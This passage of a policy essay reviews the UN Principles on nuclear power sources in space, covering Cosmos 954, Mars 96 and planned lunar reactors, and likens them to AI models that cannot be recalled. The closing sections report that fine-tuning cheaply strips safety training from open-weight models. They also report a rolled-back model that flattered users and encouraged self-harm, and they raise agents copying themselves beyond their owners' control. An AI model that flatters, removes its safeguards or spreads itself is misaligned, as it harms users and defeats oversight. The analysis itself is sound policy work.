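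The calculation is harder because the orbit must also keep the risks to other missions and of collision to a minimum, and the operator must consider whether the pieces of a destroyed reactor would stay up long enough too. Small, light fragments usually fall sooner than an intact reactor because they experience more drag for their weight. Rossi y Costa reports that Russia estimated in 1995 that a reactor at 950 km would collide with a piece of debris larger than half a centimetre about once in 75 years. That is about four hits per reactor in 300 years, though the estimated rate for debris larger than 15 cm was much lower. Britain argued that states could not adequately define a safe orbit until they had dealt with space debris. Bennett thought that many of the power sources already in orbit could probably be found to break the rule, and the Principles do not require anyone to move them.

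### Rules for radioisotope generators

Waiting for radioactive material to decay works much less well for a radioisotope generator than for a reactor. After 300 years, more than 9 per cent of the generator's plutonium-238 is left, compared with a thousandth of a reactor's strontium, and ten half-lives would take nearly nine centuries. No orbit can protect people from an accident during launch, either.

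The Principles therefore rely on the capsule. It must withstand the heat and forces of re-entry, and on impact it must scatter no radioactive material, so that a recovery team can clear the area "completely". The United States had adopted this approach after its 1964 accident, and the Principles made it an international rule. Operators may use generators on missions that leave the Earth's gravity, or in Earth orbit if they store them in a high orbit afterwards. In either case "ultimate disposal is necessary", a phrase that Bennett dismisses as meaningless.

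Bennett also considers the containment rule impossible to meet, because an analyst can always imagine a capsule striking a surface hard and sharp enough to split it. Even an intact generator would expose anyone who stayed close to it to more than the 1 mSv limit. The United States wanted the rule to require that the material be kept localised. The adopted wording is stricter for a generator than for a reactor. This is hard to justify by risk, since the reactor core of Cosmos 954 was scattered over a large part of Canada, while a fallen generator might lie in one place.

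### What counts as a credible accident

Principle 3 requires designers to plan for "foreseeable" accidents and to prevent an accidental start in "all possible events". No design could do this if the words were taken literally. Bennett compares it to requiring a car that copes with every accident anyone can foresee. Other delegations refused to change Principle 3, so the drafters limited both phrases in Principle 2, which defines them as covering "only credible possibilities for purposes of safety analysis".

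The change narrows the range of accidents a designer must consider. Benko and colleagues read it as covering malfunctions that have already occurred or are likely to occur. Some such limit is unavoidable, but the Principles do not say how unlikely an event must be before it stops being credible. According to Bennett, Sholtis and Rashkow, some delegations in the technical discussions that ended in 1981 treated an accident as improbable if its chance was below one in a thousand per mission. An accident just below that threshold would still have about a 3 per cent chance of happening at least once in thirty flights.

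A clean record does not settle the matter either. The fifteen successes before Cosmos 954 were too few to show that failure was a remote possibility. At 95 per cent confidence, they are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 18 per cent.

### The safety assessment

Principle 4 requires the launching state to ensure that a "thorough and comprehensive" safety assessment is done before launch. The assessment must cover every relevant phase of the mission and every system involved: the rocket, the spacecraft, the power source, and the equipment used to control and communicate with the craft from the ground. It must also respect the criteria of Principle 3, so it too is limited to credible accidents. The preamble says the assessment should include probabilistic risk analysis, which estimates numerically how likely each possible failure is and how much harm it would cause.

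The state must publish the results of its assessment before each launch, along with an approximate launch date if feasible, and tell the UN Secretary-General how other states can obtain them. It need not publish the assessment itself. Benko and colleagues defend this because a full assessment might fill several files of hundreds of pages and reveal trade secrets, whereas a summary could be clear to a reader with general technical knowledge. They estimate that preparing the results might have to begin more than a year ahead, and negotiations between states that share a mission three years ahead.

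Canada had wanted a separate duty to notify the UN before launch, but the Soviet Union repeatedly rejected this. Publishing the results of a safety assessment partly serves the same purpose, because it reveals that a state intends to launch a nuclear power source. Under this rule, the Soviet Union could not have described Cosmos 954 simply as a satellite with scientific equipment.

The duty still leaves other states with little power. No outside body reviews or approves the assessment, and the results can appear shortly before launch, because the only deadline is "prior to each launch". A government that finds the results unconvincing has no right under the Principles to an answer to its questions, because Principle 6 requires consultation only from states that have already given notice of a malfunction.

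### Written after an accident, applied before launch

States drafted the Principles in response to an accident, but most of the detail applies before launch. Once Cosmos 954 was tumbling, its owner could only warn people and offer help. To prevent the harm, a rule had to govern the orbit, the disposal system and the design of the core, all of which the Soviet Union had settled before September 1977. The same reasoning applies to any other product that its maker cannot recall, including a published AI model.

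The duties before launch are also the ones states hedged most. Christol (1993), in *General Assembly Resolution and Principles*, records that states spent much of the time from 1978 to 1992 agreeing on Principle 3, and that they reached agreement by using qualifying phrases such as "highly reliable" and "high degree of confidence". In *Nuclear Power Sources (NPS) for Space Objects*, Christol (1993) worries that such language weakens important safety criteria, but concedes that earlier space treaties are no more precise and that technical manuals could supply the numbers.

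Vague wording does more harm in the rules that apply before launch than in those that apply afterwards. Other countries can track a falling satellite with their own radar, as the Americans did in January 1978, and can tell when its owner is withholding information. But they cannot check for themselves whether a disposal system is "highly reliable", so they must depend on what the launching state chooses to publish.

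### Warning and help after a malfunction

Principle 5 contains a duty to warn, which Canada could not cite in 1979. If a spacecraft is malfunctioning and there is a risk that radioactive material will return to the Earth, the launching state must inform the "States concerned" and the Secretary-General as soon as it knows of the malfunction.

The notice has a fixed format with two parts. The first covers the spacecraft: the launching state and a contact address, the international designation, the date and place of launch, the general function, and the data needed to predict how long it will stay up and where it may fall. The second covers the radiological risk: whether the power source is a reactor or a generator, and the probable physical form, amount and general radiological characteristics of the material likely to reach the ground. This information would have answered some of Canada's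 questions to Moscow. But Benko and colleagues point out that the notice need not include the chemical composition of the fuel, the size of the particles or the mass of the reactor, which would help show whether the core would burn up.

The launching state must update the notice as often as practicable, and more often as re-entry approaches, because the predictions are uncertain. The working group's 1981 report put the error at about 10 per cent of the remaining lifetime. A forecast made ten days ahead could be wrong by a day, and one made ten hours ahead by an hour, in which a satellite travels more than halfway round the world. Even an hour before impact, Benko and colleagues write, the best prediction is an area some thousand kilometres long and about a thousand wide. Almost every country under the satellite's path is therefore a state concerned early on, and later notices mainly allow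 most of them to stand down.

The rule would have required a much earlier warning about Cosmos 954 than the one Canada received. Notice would have been due 88 days before the crash if controllers lost the satellite on 28 October 1977 and recognised the risk of re-entry, or 18 days before if the decisive failure came on 6 January. Canada had about six days. The deadline depends on when the launching state admits that it knows of the risk, a moment that Hoskova regards as hard to judge other than subjectively.

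Part of this duty is binding under the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which states concluded in 1986 after the Chernobyl disaster. The convention covers reactors "wherever located" and radioisotopes that power space objects. A state must notify others when radioactive material has escaped or is likely to, and the release might matter for safety in another country. Hoskova notes that the responsible party has wide discretion in judging this and need not supply the data for predicting an impact. Principle 5, which is not binding, recommends that states give notice earlier, when the malfunction occurs, and include that data.

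Principle 6 requires the launching state to answer requests for more information promptly, "as far as reasonably practicable". Principle 7 requires all states with tracking facilities to share what they know with the Secretary-General and the state concerned, so that countries without radar can prepare. This duty begins "upon the notification of an expected re-entry", so if the launching state stays silent, nothing in the text clearly obliges another government to speak. The duty would have mattered most in a situation like that of January 1978, when the United States had the tracking data and the Soviet Union had issued no public notice.

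After a crash, the launching state must promptly offer to help find, recover and clean up the material, and must provide that help if the affected state asks. The affected state may turn to other states instead, as Canada did in 1978. Other capable states must help on request "to the extent possible", taking account of the special needs of developing countries.

### Responsibility, payment and revision

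Principle 8 repeats the Outer Space Treaty's rule that a state is responsible for the space activities of its private operators as well as its agencies, and makes the state responsible for their compliance with the Principles. When an international organisation flies a nuclear power source, the organisation and its participating member states share this responsibility.

For liability, Principle 9 returns to the Liability Convention's wide definition of a launching state, which covers states that launch, "procure" a launch, or lend their territory or facilities for one. A country that merely hosts a launch may therefore have no duty to assess the power source but still have to pay if it causes damage. States that launch jointly are jointly and severally liable, so a victim may claim the whole sum from any one of them. Christol objects that neither the Principles nor the treaties define what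 counts as procuring a launch. Lawyers disagree on whether a company's home state becomes liable when the company buys a launch in another country.

Principle 9 adds a rule that directly answers the dispute over Cosmos 954. Compensation "shall include" properly documented costs of search, recovery and clean-up, including help from third parties. Under this wording, Canada could have claimed for the American part of the search and would not have needed to argue that contamination was damage to property. Benko and colleagues trace the phrase about third parties to Moscow's complaint that its own experts would have done the work more cheaply. The Principles are a recommendation and cannot amend the Liability Convention, but they can give a claimant good evidence of how states now understand the word "damage". That evidence is stronger because UN resolutions seldom mention liability and the two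 conventions that followed Chernobyl left it out.

Disputes go to negotiation or "other established procedures" for peaceful settlement under Principle 10, which creates no court or panel of its own.

Principle 11 required COPUOS to reopen the Principles for revision within two years of their adoption. The usual interval was ten years, according to Hoskova, and the drafters shortened it because the technology and the advice on radiation were changing quickly. Bennett recalls that American technical experts were told this clause would eventually deal with their objections. The clause did not require any changes, and in 1997 COPUOS concluded that a revision was not necessary at that stage.

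## How well has the space regime worked?

Cosmos 954 fell in January 1978, and the General Assembly adopted the Principles in December 1992, almost fifteen years later. During the talks the Soviet Union launched about nineteen more reactors. These launches stopped in 1988, so the rules for reactors have never applied to a launch. Radioisotope generators have flown since 1992, and one accident has tested the rules for them.

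### Fifteen years of talks

Terekhov, who was a lawyer at the UN, writes in *Review and Revision of the Principles Relevant to the Use of Nuclear* (1993) that Canada led the negotiations from start to finish. By 1981 COPUOS's working group of technical experts had reported on dose limits, disposal and re-entry forecasts. Turning that advice into a legal text took much longer. Delegations agreed on Principle 3, the core of the safety rules, only in spring 1990, in informal talks at the Legal Subcommittee's session.

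COPUOS works by consensus, so a text goes forward only if no member objects. Jasentuliyana (1993), who directed UNOOSA at the time, mainly blames this rule for the delay. All 53 members had to agree, and the Cold War often put the Eastern and Western blocs on opposite sides. Consensus also gave a veto to the only two states that had flown nuclear power sources. One of them, the Soviet Union, used it to keep out a separate duty to announce launches.

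In April 1991, a year after delegations had settled Principle 3, the United States asked them to revisit the text to make it technically more credible. Critics suspected that it wanted to weaken the rules before they could affect American space reactors then under development for missile defence. Washington said it only wanted sounder engineering. Both motives may have been at work, since Bennett's objections identify real flaws in Principle 3, and fixing them would also have given American designers more freedom. According to Jasentuliyana, many delegations were inclined to agree with the Americans on the substance but feared that reopening one principle would reopen the others.

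Two concessions ended the deadlock. The drafters left Principle 3 unchanged but limited it to credible accidents through a definition in Principle 2. They also strengthened the revision clause. Canada's draft of April 1990 had called for a review within ten years. In spring 1992, some delegations asked for two to five years, and the working group's chairman proposed two. In June the chairman of COPUOS, Peter Hohenfellner, presented a complete text. The committee accepted it without changes, and Brazil's delegate described the result as an "equal distribution of discontent". The clause now said that COPUOS would reopen the Principles "for revision" within two years, where it had previously said "review". States that disliked Principle 3 could therefore accept it as provisional.

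Few of the governments that welcomed the Principles treated them as finished. At a General Assembly committee in October 1992, Britain said on behalf of the European Community that states would need to revisit them soon, and the Philippines wanted them in a legal instrument that states could enforce (United Nations, *Summary Record of the 7th Meeting*, 1992).

Governments moved much faster after Chernobyl. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and by 26 September states had adopted two conventions at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), one on early notification of a nuclear accident and one on assistance after it. Both bind the states that join them, and Jasentuliyana thinks both clearly apply to nuclear power sources in space. On that reading, a binding duty to warn about a falling reactor existed six years before the non-binding Principles.

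Chernobyl was a far bigger accident, which explains part of the difference. The conventions also asked for less. They require a government to tell others about an accident and let it ask them for help, but they don't require any state to change a design or show anyone a safety assessment. COPUOS negotiated the duty to warn and the design rules as one package, so the easier duty to warn had to wait for agreement on the design rules. If it had split them, states might have had a warning rule for falling satellites in the early 1980s. Governments writing rules for AI could also separate the two, and require reports of a loss of control before they agree on how to assess a model.

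Having two sets of rules also has a drawback. Jasentuliyana reports that some provisions of the conventions contradict the Principles, and suggests that a revised text refer to the conventions so that the two fit together.

### What flew in the meantime

The Outer Space Institute's *Handle with Care* (2026), a Canadian report on nuclear technology in space, counts 35 Soviet reactor satellites between 1967 and 1988. The Russian Federation's *Use of Nuclear Power Sources in Outer Space* (1997), a paper for COPUOS, counts 33, starting in 1970. The two missing from the Russian count are probably early flights.

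Two of the 33 satellites tested a new type of reactor at 800 km and stayed there. The other 31 flew at about 265 km, so each had to raise its reactor to a storage orbit at the end of the mission. By the Russian figures, this manoeuvre failed once in the fourteen flights up to and including Cosmos 954. It failed twice in the seventeen flights from 1980 onwards, and about once in ten flights overall. These numbers are too small to show that disposal became less reliable after the accident, but they show no improvement either.

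Jasentuliyana's criticism of the phrase "highly reliable" fits this record. A disposal system can pass every ground test and count as highly reliable until it fails, as the one on Cosmos 954 did.

The Soviet redesign, which pushed the fuel out of its vessel so that it would burn up more completely, reduced the harm when disposal failed. The re-entry of Cosmos 1402 in 1983 tested the redesign. The satellite re-entered in January, and its core followed in February over the South Atlantic, about 1,600 km east of Brazil. Scientists found radioactive strontium in rain in Arkansas soon afterwards, and more than a year later they detected 44 kg of additional uranium-235 in the stratosphere.

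That is more uranium than the 20 to 31 kg Bennett estimated for an entire core. It fits better with the roughly 50 kg that the Outer Space Institute gives for Cosmos 954. If the larger figure is right, most of the core of Cosmos 1402 burned up at high altitude, as its designers intended. People on the ground were safer than in 1978, though the method still relied on burn-up.

Cosmos 1900, launched in 1987, nearly became the third reactor to fall. In 1988 its disposal system worked only in part and left the reactor at about 716 km instead of the planned 1,000 km. The Outer Space Institute thinks it will probably re-enter within the next century. After 100 years about 9 per cent of its strontium-90 would remain. Buden's figures suggest a longer stay, since they give an orbital lifetime of 300 years from a starting height of 740 km. Either way, the reactor's orbit is lower than the Principles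 now recommend.

The last reactor satellite, Cosmos 1932, also flew in 1988. Russia reported in 1997 that orbits between 700 and 1,000 km held fifteen complete reactors with their fuel and sixteen ejected fuel assemblies. The American SNAP-10A brings the total to 32 used cores. The Principles came after the last launch, so they could do nothing about any of these cores. When a technology cannot be recalled, slow negotiation leaves more time for releases that later rules cannot undo.

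#### Leaking coolant

Ejecting the fuel created a new problem because it also released the liquid sodium-potassium alloy in the reactor's main cooling circuit into space. In a 1997 paper, Russia told COPUOS that the liquid evaporated into fine particles that soon fell out of orbit, and that the coolant's radioactivity, about 10 curies at shutdown, had a half-life of less than 15 hours. Russia concluded that the practice "fully complies" with the Principles.

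Russia was right about the radioactivity. Two weeks is more than 22 half-lives, which reduces 10 curies to about two millionths of a curie. But it was wrong about the particles, because the Outer Space Institute reports that droplets from a few millimetres to a few centimetres across still circle the Earth at altitudes of 850 to 1,000 km. They are the second-largest source of debris at around 900 km, after fragments of broken-up spacecraft. In one NASA projection, they account for 13 to 16 per cent of collisions between small debris and large satellites. Recent surveys found droplets at altitudes that drag should have cleared by now, which suggests that some of the old reactors are still leaking.

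Principle 3 requires that a storage orbit minimize the risk to other missions, so Russia's claim to comply was at best incomplete. Other states could read the claim in a UN document, but the Principles set up no body to check it.

### Mars 96

The only spacecraft known to have fallen to Earth with a nuclear power source since 1992 is Mars 96, a Russian Mars probe. Its four landing craft carried eighteen small batteries containing about 200 grams of plutonium-238 in total, roughly a fifth of what the American generator had released in 1964.

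Russia followed the Principles before launch, though barely. Its notice, *Note verbale datée du 15 novembre 1996, adressée au Secrétaire général* (1996), is one paragraph long. Russia wrote that, in accordance with the Principles, it would launch the probe from Baikonur the next day with plutonium heat sources totalling 153 watts. It described the sources as sealed, highly reliable and in line with national and international safety requirements. It gave no accident scenarios, probabilities or doses, and did not explain how other states could obtain its safety assessment. The UN circulated the notice on 20 November, three days after the probe had fallen.

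The launch went well, but an engine burn that should have sent the probe towards Mars failed. *The probe that fell to Earth* (Oberg, 1999, *New Scientist*) gives the most detailed account. Russia normally stationed a ship off Africa to monitor this burn, but had sold most of its tracking ships for scrap, and the last one was rusting in harbour. The probe separated from the rocket stage on schedule, fired its own small engine and entered a long, low orbit. Controllers in Crimea realised what had happened when the probe passed over them, but then lost contact for good. It re-entered four to five hours after launch.

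American trackers assumed that the probe was still attached to the rocket stage, which remained in orbit for another day. They forecast that the stage would fall near Australia, and President Clinton telephoned the Australian prime minister to offer help. The stage came down in the Pacific without the plutonium, which had already fallen elsewhere.

Russia told the UN on 18 November, in its *Note verbale en date du 18 novembre 1996, adressée au Secrétaire général* (1996), that the probe had fallen into the Pacific and that its plutonium sources would not break up under any circumstances. Oberg reports that at a press conference in Moscow the same day, officials could say only that the plutonium had come down somewhere along a track from the eastern Pacific across South America to the middle of the Atlantic.

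Almost two weeks after the accident, US Space Command corrected its mistake and said any surviving debris would have fallen along a 200-mile strip covering parts of the Pacific, Chile and Bolivia. On 29 November the Permanent Mission of Chile (1996) told the UN that debris had probably landed on Chilean territory. A week later the mission forwarded an account from Russia, which still maintained that the fragments had fallen into the sea off the Chilean coast and ruled out any contamination (Permanent Mission of Chile, 1996). The account described two layers of containment around the plutonium and tests for heat, explosion, impact and immersion in salt water. Russia offered to answer questions and invited the ambassadors of Chile, Peru, Bolivia and Argentina to a briefing on 2 December.

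Nobody organised a search. Luis Barrera, a Chilean astronomer, collected eyewitness reports and concluded that the remains fell between the coast near Tocopilla and the Bolivian city of Oruro. In March 1997 Space Command conceded that an impact on land was a reasonable conclusion. Barrera complained that nobody had even given Chile drawings of the hardware, and the then head of NASA's space science said that the United States had no responsibility for it. The risk is probably small. Otto Raabe, a toxicologist at the University of California, told Oberg that the capsules would be dangerous mainly if something ground the plutonium into dust that people could inhale. But people in the high Andes would be tempted to keep a battery the size of a film canister that stays warm, and in 1970 Soviet soldiers used one from a crashed rocket as a hand-warmer.

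Oberg's article wrongly says that searchers in Canada recovered all the nuclear material from Cosmos 954, so its details deserve some caution, but the official notes confirm the main sequence of events.

Russia behaved better in 1996 than the Soviet Union had in 1978. It told the world beforehand that the probe carried plutonium, reported the accident within two days, and answered questions from the affected countries within weeks. The probe's designers had built the plutonium capsules to survive re-entry and impact, as the Principles recommend, and nobody has reported any contamination. But a warning before re-entry would have had to reach South America within a few hours, and Russia did not yet know where the probe would fall. The Principles were written for a slow decline from orbit, with notices that become more precise as re-entry approaches. When re-entry follows a failure within hours,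 people on the ground depend almost entirely on the capsules' design and on an honest estimate of where to look afterwards.

### Have the Principles changed what states do?

NASA publishes environmental impact statements for its missions that carry nuclear generators, with estimates of accident probabilities and radiation doses. These are the fullest public assessments of any such launches, but they are weak evidence that the Principles work, because American environmental law requires them. NASA issued one for its Galileo probe to Jupiter in 1989, three years before the Principles existed.

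China flew generators on its Chang'e lunar landers in 2013 and 2018, according to the Outer Space Institute, and India's Chandrayaan-3 mission of 2023 carried two small heaters containing radioactive americium. The americium provided heat but no electricity, so the Principles, which cover only electricity generation, did not apply to India's mission.

Russia's use of the Principles is the best evidence that a non-binding text can influence a government. Russia cited them in its launch notice for Mars 96, in its explanation to the South American governments and in its 1997 defence of the ejected coolant. In 2023 it described them to COPUOS as one of the field's two fundamental documents. When a government keeps citing a rule, others have a standard to hold it to, even without a court. In 1993, Terekhov already credited the Principles with strong political and moral force.

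The Outer Space Institute reports that designers of nuclear spacecraft engines now intend to switch on their reactors only after the spacecraft leave the atmosphere. The Principles do not cover engines, so this may show that the rules have influence beyond their scope. But in 1965, before the Principles existed, the United States also waited until its SNAP-10A reactor was in orbit to start it, and engineers have their own reasons not to make a reactor highly radioactive until it is far from people.

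The delay also had benefits. A quick agreement would probably have contained the working group's 1980 public dose limit, which was five times the final one. Jasentuliyana defends the imperfect text on the grounds that technology will always move ahead of any rule and that waiting for a perfect rule means having none. The Outer Space Treaty has served well with almost no technical detail, but nuclear safety rules need a good deal of detail, and experts from rival states needed time to agree on it. Jasentuliyana headed the UN's space office and so had an interest in the outcome, but the later, lower dose limit supports the argument.

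This defence works best for the design rules. It does not explain why states took as long to agree on a simple duty to warn, or why they did not revise the text after adopting it.

### The revision that never came

The clause that persuaded doubtful states to accept the Principles had little effect. It set a deadline of 14 December 1994 for reopening them, but Terekhov argues that only the General Assembly could decide to reopen them, because it had adopted them.

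In February 1993 COPUOS's scientific subcommittee listed possible changes, including a wider scope, a definition of acceptable risk and rules on collisions with debris, but recommended none of them. The legal subcommittee met that spring, received no working papers and decided to wait for the scientific subcommittee. Some delegations feared that an immediate revision would suggest that the Principles had been flawed from the start. In June the full committee agreed that states should implement the Principles and review them "to consider whether revision is necessary". This was much weaker than reopening the Principles for revision, and in 1997 COPUOS decided to leave them as they were for the time being.

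The Liability Convention and the Convention on Registration of Space Objects also contain review clauses, and the General Assembly had already reviewed them in 1982 and 1986 without changing either.

In the 1993 talks, the legal subcommittee discussed in most detail what rights a state has when it disagrees with another state's safety assessment. It reached no answer, and the question remains open. Jasentuliyana proposed that the dose limits automatically follow the latest advice of the International Commission on Radiological Protection and the IAEA whenever that advice became stricter. This would have kept the most technical part of the text current without further negotiation, but COPUOS never adopted it.

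The Principles have not been revised since 1992. According to UNOOSA's *Working Group on the Use of Nuclear Power Sources in Outer Space*, COPUOS's experts returned to the subject in 2017 and, after a pandemic delay, reported in 2023 on ways to improve the Principles' technical content and scope. They then began a new five-year work plan.

### Supplements in place of revision

States added new documents instead. In 2007 the scientific subcommittee and the IAEA agreed to write a Safety Framework for Nuclear Power Source Applications in Outer Space together, and COPUOS adopted it in 2009. Writing it took two years rather than fifteen, partly because the IAEA already had procedures for writing safety standards, as UNOOSA explains. The Framework is also voluntary, so states risked little by accepting it.

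The Framework sets goals for a mission from design to the end of its service and lets each state decide how to meet them. Governments should make sure that using nuclear power is well justified and should prepare for emergencies. The organisations that build and fly the equipment should assess radiation risks, design for safety and build a safety culture, in which people at every level habitually put safety first. The call for justification partly meets Britain's request in the 1990s that states be required to show a mission was worth its risk.

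Principle 8 already makes states responsible for private operators, so the Outer Space Institute is not quite right to say that the Principles ignore private companies and that the Framework filled this gap. The Framework does, however, address those operators directly. Neither document has a body to check whether anyone follows it.

The United States rewrote its launch rules in August 2019, when President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 20 (NSPM-20). The memorandum sorts launches into three tiers by the amount of radioactive material on board, the type of system and the likelihood of a harmful dose. The head of the agency sponsoring a mission can approve a launch in the lowest two tiers, but the third needs the president's approval. The second tier includes reactors that run on low-enriched uranium, and the third includes those that run on highly enriched uranium.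 A standing board of experts from several agencies reviews missions in the upper two tiers, replacing the panels the government used to set up for each mission.

NSPM-20 also puts numbers on what the Principles call "extremely small" probabilities. It gives mission planners these limits for an accident that exposes any member of the public:

| Dose to the most exposed person | Highest acceptable probability |
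|---|---|
| 0.25 to 50 mSv | 1 in 100 |
| 50 to 250 mSv | 1 in 10,000 |
| Above 250 mSv | 1 in 100,000 |

The table allows doses far above the Principles' limit of 1 mSv a year if they are unlikely enough. It is still more useful to a reviewer, who can compare a calculated risk with a number and reject the mission if the risk is too high. The United States reported the new process to COPUOS in a working paper, but other governments have no part in the review. Cerezo (2026), in *Reactors on the Moon, Rules Still on Earth*, objects that each country asks the others to trust an assessment they cannot read.

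### Reactors for the Moon and Mars

No state has launched a reactor for decades, but several governments now plan to. According to the law firm Orrick's briefing *Reactors to Rockets* (2026), an executive order of December 2025 made it American policy to deploy reactors in orbit and on the Moon by the end of the decade, and a memorandum of April 2026 set out how federal agencies should do it. NASA plans to launch Space Reactor-1 Freedom, a spacecraft with reactor-powered electric thrusters, towards Mars in 2028. The American armed forces are to have a reactor in space by 2031, according to SpaceQ's *White House directs accelerated space nuclear power initiative*.

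The timetable for lunar reactors has also been moved up. In the spring, NASA planned to put reactors on the surface during the 2033 to 2036 phase of its moon base, according to the American Nuclear Society's *OSTP memo guides space nuclear plan*. In August it asked contractors for a reactor that could be ready to launch by December 2030, according to nuclear-news' *US, China And Russia Race To Build Nuclear Reactors On The Moon* (2026). Russia is working with China on a lunar reactor called Selena, due by 2036.

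These dates may well slip. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, says the United States has spent more than $20 billion on dozens of space nuclear projects and flown only one reactor, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *White House Releases Space Nuclear Initiative*. A joint NASA-military project to test a nuclear rocket ended in 2025. But in October 2026 NASA and the Department of Energy signed another agreement to speed up the work. Grossman, a critic of nuclear power in space, expects the expansion to bring more accidents at launch and on re-entry (*The Nuclear-NASA Era?*, 2026).

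The Principles fit these plans badly. They exclude propulsion, so they do not seem to cover the reactor on the Mars craft, and it is unclear whether they apply to the Moon. Terekhov found that the drafters had been thinking about satellites in Earth orbit, but found no sign that they meant to exclude the Moon. Jasentuliyana saw the same ambiguity in 1993 and thought there was no hurry to resolve it, because nobody was likely to put a reactor there soon.

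The fuel rule now discourages the use of a fuel that poses less weapons risk. NASA wants its lunar reactor to run on uranium enriched to just under 20 per cent, which is harder to turn into a bomb than the highly enriched uranium that the Principles require. Even this fuel raises some concern, since researchers argued in *Science* in 2024 that the quantities in new reactor designs would be enough for a weapon, and that governments should guard any uranium enriched above 10 to 12 per cent as strictly as highly enriched uranium. According to Cerezo, citing a *New York Times* investigation, at least one likely bidder for NASA's reactor is developing a design that uses highly enriched fuel, and Russia has not said which fuel it will use.

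The Principles also say little about what should happen to a lunar reactor at the end of its life. American and Russian officials told the newspaper that they would leave the radioactive material on the Moon. Rosatom, Russia's nuclear company, declined to comment because its space programme is classified.

Cerezo thinks that a new treaty is unlikely and proposes that, before launching a lunar reactor, states tell COPUOS what fuel and shielding it has, how large a safety zone they will claim around it and what will happen to it afterwards. The Outer Space Institute would go further and have inspectors, perhaps from the IAEA, check payloads before launch. Its main concern is nuclear weapons in orbit, but the same inspections could show how much nuclear material a craft carries. In 1988 the Soviet Union offered to admit international inspectors to its launch sites if others did the same and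 agreed to ban weapons in space. The United States, which was developing space-based missile defences, refused.

COPUOS is still gathering information. From 2024 to 2028, its working group plans to collect details of future missions, particularly those with reactors, analyse what they mean for safety and then recommend what to do. If the launch and the working group both keep to schedule, the first reactor sent into space in forty years will launch in 2028, the year the group is due to finish.

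## Which AI systems cannot be recalled?

The Soviet Union had no way to retrieve Cosmos 954 once it was tumbling. Some AI developers can withdraw a released model within days, but others gave up that ability, usually on purpose, when they let the public download the weights.

### Models that stay with the provider

Users of a hosted model never hold a copy of it. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026), this allows the provider to monitor use, limit its rate, investigate abuse, close accounts, update the safeguards or shut the model down after release, without users' help.

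In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and restored the previous version. According to Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, outside evaluators found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Users did not have to return anything or even know there was a problem.

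A rollback cannot undo conversations people have already had, and it happens only if someone notices the fault and the provider is willing to act. It also works only while the model's weights stay on the provider's computers. If a thief or an employee copied them, the provider could shut down its own service but not the stolen copy.

### Models that anyone can download

Later in 2025 OpenAI also released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. Casper and colleagues put its downloads from Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, at over three million a month. That overstates the number of users, since one company's automated systems may download the same file many times. The exact number hardly matters for a recall, because OpenAI would have to find every copy, and people could start sharing the model again from a single copy it missed.

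The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July (Sharma, 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*). Independent measures placed the model within one generation of the best American ones. During the eleven days between announcement and publication, Moonshot could still have cancelled the release, as a launch team can stop a countdown.

After publication, developers lose control in several ways, and each comes from something that users ordinarily do with a model.

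When someone copies a model to a computer the developer cannot see, the developer can no longer read requests, limit the rate of use or close accounts. Providers of hosted models also run separate filters that check requests and answers for signs of harm. A developer can publish such filters with the weights, but Casper and colleagues point out that anyone who holds the model can easily disable them.

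**Fine-tuning** is further training on a fairly small set of examples that changes the model's weights. It can remove safeguards that the developer trained into the model, such as a tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Toh and Jain cite researchers who undid the safety training of a large Llama 2 model from Meta with less than $200 of computing, and others who needed only about a hundred examples. Even fine-tuning for harmless purposes can weaken safeguards.

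Those experiments used models that are now old, but Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning can undo the safeguards of any model, and that protective techniques can only increase the work required. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

Fine-tuning also makes the developer's pre-release safety assessment less useful, because the assessment covered the original model. Toh and Jain note that nothing requires anyone to test the altered versions before using them. Researchers have also removed safeguards from hosted models by fine-tuning them where the provider allows it, but those models stay on the provider's computers, where the provider can detect the change and withdraw access.

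**Compression**, which engineers call quantisation, stores each weight with fewer digits. A model with 26 billion weights takes up 52 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 13 gigabytes at 4 bits, usually with some loss of quality. This weakens the unplanned control that hardware prices provide. When a model needs a data centre, the company renting out the machines can refuse a customer, but no such company is involved once the model fits on a computer in an office or a bedroom.

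In **redistribution**, users upload their altered versions of a model, and other people download those and alter them again. Toh and Jain write that public repositories hold millions of models, many derived from a comparatively small number of originals, and that responsibility becomes harder to trace at each step. If OpenAI deleted its page for gpt-oss-120b, the derived versions would remain on other people's pages.

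Redistribution also makes notification difficult. Under the 1992 Principles, a state whose reactor is falling must tell the countries at risk, and it can use the orbit to work out which countries those are. A developer that discovers a dangerous flaw in its open-weight model does not know who is using the model. The developer can publish a warning, but someone running a third-hand version under another name may never learn that the warning applies to them.

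#### What the developer keeps

Moonshot still has some influence over Kimi K3. Its licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement, which gives Moonshot legal power over companies that operate openly but very little over private users. Sharma argues that the supplier's real power lies in the next release, because countries that build on a model will want its successor. China is reportedly considering export controls on the weights of its most advanced models. Such controls could keep future models from going abroad, but they would not affect the copies of Kimi K3 already there.

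A government can also remove AI models from its own computers. A defence bill of December 2025 ordered the Pentagon to remove models by the Chinese company DeepSeek within 30 days. The Pentagon can do this because it knows which computers it owns, but the order does not apply to other people's computers.

Removing a foreign technology is hard even when it consists of physical equipment that its owners can find. The United States first set aside $1.9 billion to remove Chinese equipment from rural telephone networks. The approved costs rose to $4.98 billion, and six years later the work is unfinished. Sharma concludes that model weights cannot be removed the way radios can, and that a complete ban on downloading them might not be lawful.

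The safeguards most likely to last do not rely on control after release. One approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. Casper and colleagues report studies in which this greatly reduced what models knew about biological risks, and one filtering system used less than 1 per cent of the computing power of the training that followed, though it also discarded many harmless documents. Another group applied filtering to gpt-oss and found it ineffective, so the details evidently matter. The American plutonium capsule similarly has to survive a crash without help from the ground. Unlike the capsule, though, a model may face deliberate attempts to defeat its safeguard, because users may try to teach it what its developer left out.

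### Agents that copy themselves

When a model's weights are published, a person decides to make each copy. An agent that could copy itself to other people's machines could spread without anyone making that decision, and the machines' owners might not notice. Asking every known user to delete the model would then not stop it from running.

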